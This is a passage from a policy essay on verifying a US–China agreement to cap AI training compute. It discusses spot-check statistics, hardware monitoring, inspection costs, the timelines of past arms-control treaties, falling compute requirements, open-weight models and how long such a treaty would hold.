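Sixty checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 5% of the record. If it falsified only 1%, inspectors would need about 300 checks for the same chance. In a run divided into 10,000 equal segments, 300 checks would take 3% of the computing power used for the original run.

This confirms that a declared run is what the developer says it is, but inspectors also have to account for all the chip time the developer didn't declare. A developer that hid a tenth of the work done on 10,000 H100s over a year could perform more than 10²⁵ undeclared operations, over ten times MIRI's cap.

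Each side will also suspect that the other's inspectors are spies. The two governments could run the checks in a sealed room, on hardware that both have examined, and release only a pass or fail result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to oversee large-scale AI work confidentially. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. A government that cheated would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested by people trying to fool them.

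The verification methods are at very different stages of readiness. Governments could start watching large data centres from space and comparing chip sales records almost immediately. Inspections using seals and cameras mainly require an agreement, not new technology. Reliable checks on workloads need several kinds of hardware that nobody has yet tested against a government determined to evade them. MIRI believes its proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but the proposal relies on shutting down or closely monitoring most computing where more precise tools are missing.

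Paying for inspections is unlikely to be the obstacle. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has a regular budget of a few hundred million euros a year. Investment in AI infrastructure is close to $1 trillion a year, so an AI inspectorate with ten times the agency's budget would cost less than 1% of that. The larger losses would be business secrets and the revenue from models that companies could no longer build.

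### What more time would do for an agreement

Past agreements give a rough idea of how long negotiations take:

| Agreement | Start | Signed | Date if a similar effort began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline | October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis | June 1963 | September 2027 |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | Mid-2029 |
| Partial nuclear test ban | October 1958 | August 1963 | Late 2031 |
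| Intermediate-range missile treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | Early 2033 |
| START I, which cut long-range weapons | June 1982 | July 1991 | Early 2036 |

Of these agreements, only the hotline could be negotiated in time if AGI arrives in 2027. An arrival in 2032 would leave time for something like SALT I or the test ban. The two treaties with the most intrusive inspections took the longest to negotiate, and a training cap would need inspections at least as intrusive. Disagreement over inspections can also narrow a treaty, as it did with the test ban. Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, and left underground testing legal.

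Fear can make governments move faster, as it did after the Cuban missile crisis, but a later AGI date may leave them feeling less urgency for several years. Trade quarrels could also interrupt the talks, just as American arms sales to Taiwan led Beijing to suspend nuclear arms-control talks with Washington in July 2024.

Extra years would help the engineers. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip from the start of 2029 has monitoring features, those chips will make up 94% of all the chips ever sold by the start of 2032. The older chips would hardly matter by then, so negotiators wouldn't have to replace them. This works only if Chinese chipmakers build in the same features and both sides trust the designs. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could also help monitor arms agreements, though each side would need to trust the AI doing the monitoring.

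Officials could use the same years to practise on easier agreements. If the two governments exchange a few honest warnings through the incident channel, each will learn whom to contact and whether the other's account proves accurate. Exchanging testing methods would introduce the technical staff who would later negotiate a cap. These steps would not prove that either government will keep a more demanding promise, but they would show how each behaves when keeping a promise causes it minor embarrassment.

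Other changes would make verification harder each year. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei, the company makes chips equivalent to 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The same 20% counting error would leave the equivalent of 2.4 to 3.6 million H100s uncounted, at least as much as the middle estimates of China's total stock in late 2025. Inspectors would need to be inside the factories before production reached that level, because they could not reconstruct earlier output with much confidence.

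A fixed cap would also become ineffective as training requires less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train in 2027 would take about 4 × 10²¹ in 2032. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, could then train it in about eight days. At Scher's estimates of 16-fold or more, the same chips would be enough within two years. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would soon have to police ordinary computers. This is why MIRI also wants to restrict research. That would slow the fall in compute requirements, but governments would have to monitor what scientists think about and write down, which they can't do by counting chips or using satellites.

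Open weights can't be recalled once they are published. Thousands of people may already have copies of Kimi K3, and a treaty signed in 2031 wouldn't affect models published before it. A country or criminal group could train those models further with much less compute than it took to make them. A two-country agreement would still slow the development of new frontier models, but each year of open releases gives everyone else more capable models to start from. A limit on publishing weights may therefore be worth seeking earlier than a cap on training. China would give up more under such a limit, because its companies publish more of their best models, so Washington would have to offer something in return.

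An understanding recorded only in one treasury secretary's account of a private conversation also might not last after either leader leaves office. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). But Trump leaves office in January 2029, and Xi will be 79 in 2032, when the Communist Party is due to hold a congress.

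A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and neither party is close to having that many seats. Even then, a president can withdraw. The treaty limiting missile defences, signed alongside the SALT I interim agreement, lasted 30 years before George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002. An AI agreement signed in 2029 would need to last only a few years to still be in force if AGI arrived in the early 2030s. But AGI's arrival would also give each side its strongest reason to leave, so inspectors would need to be able to detect, within weeks, preparations for a breakout.
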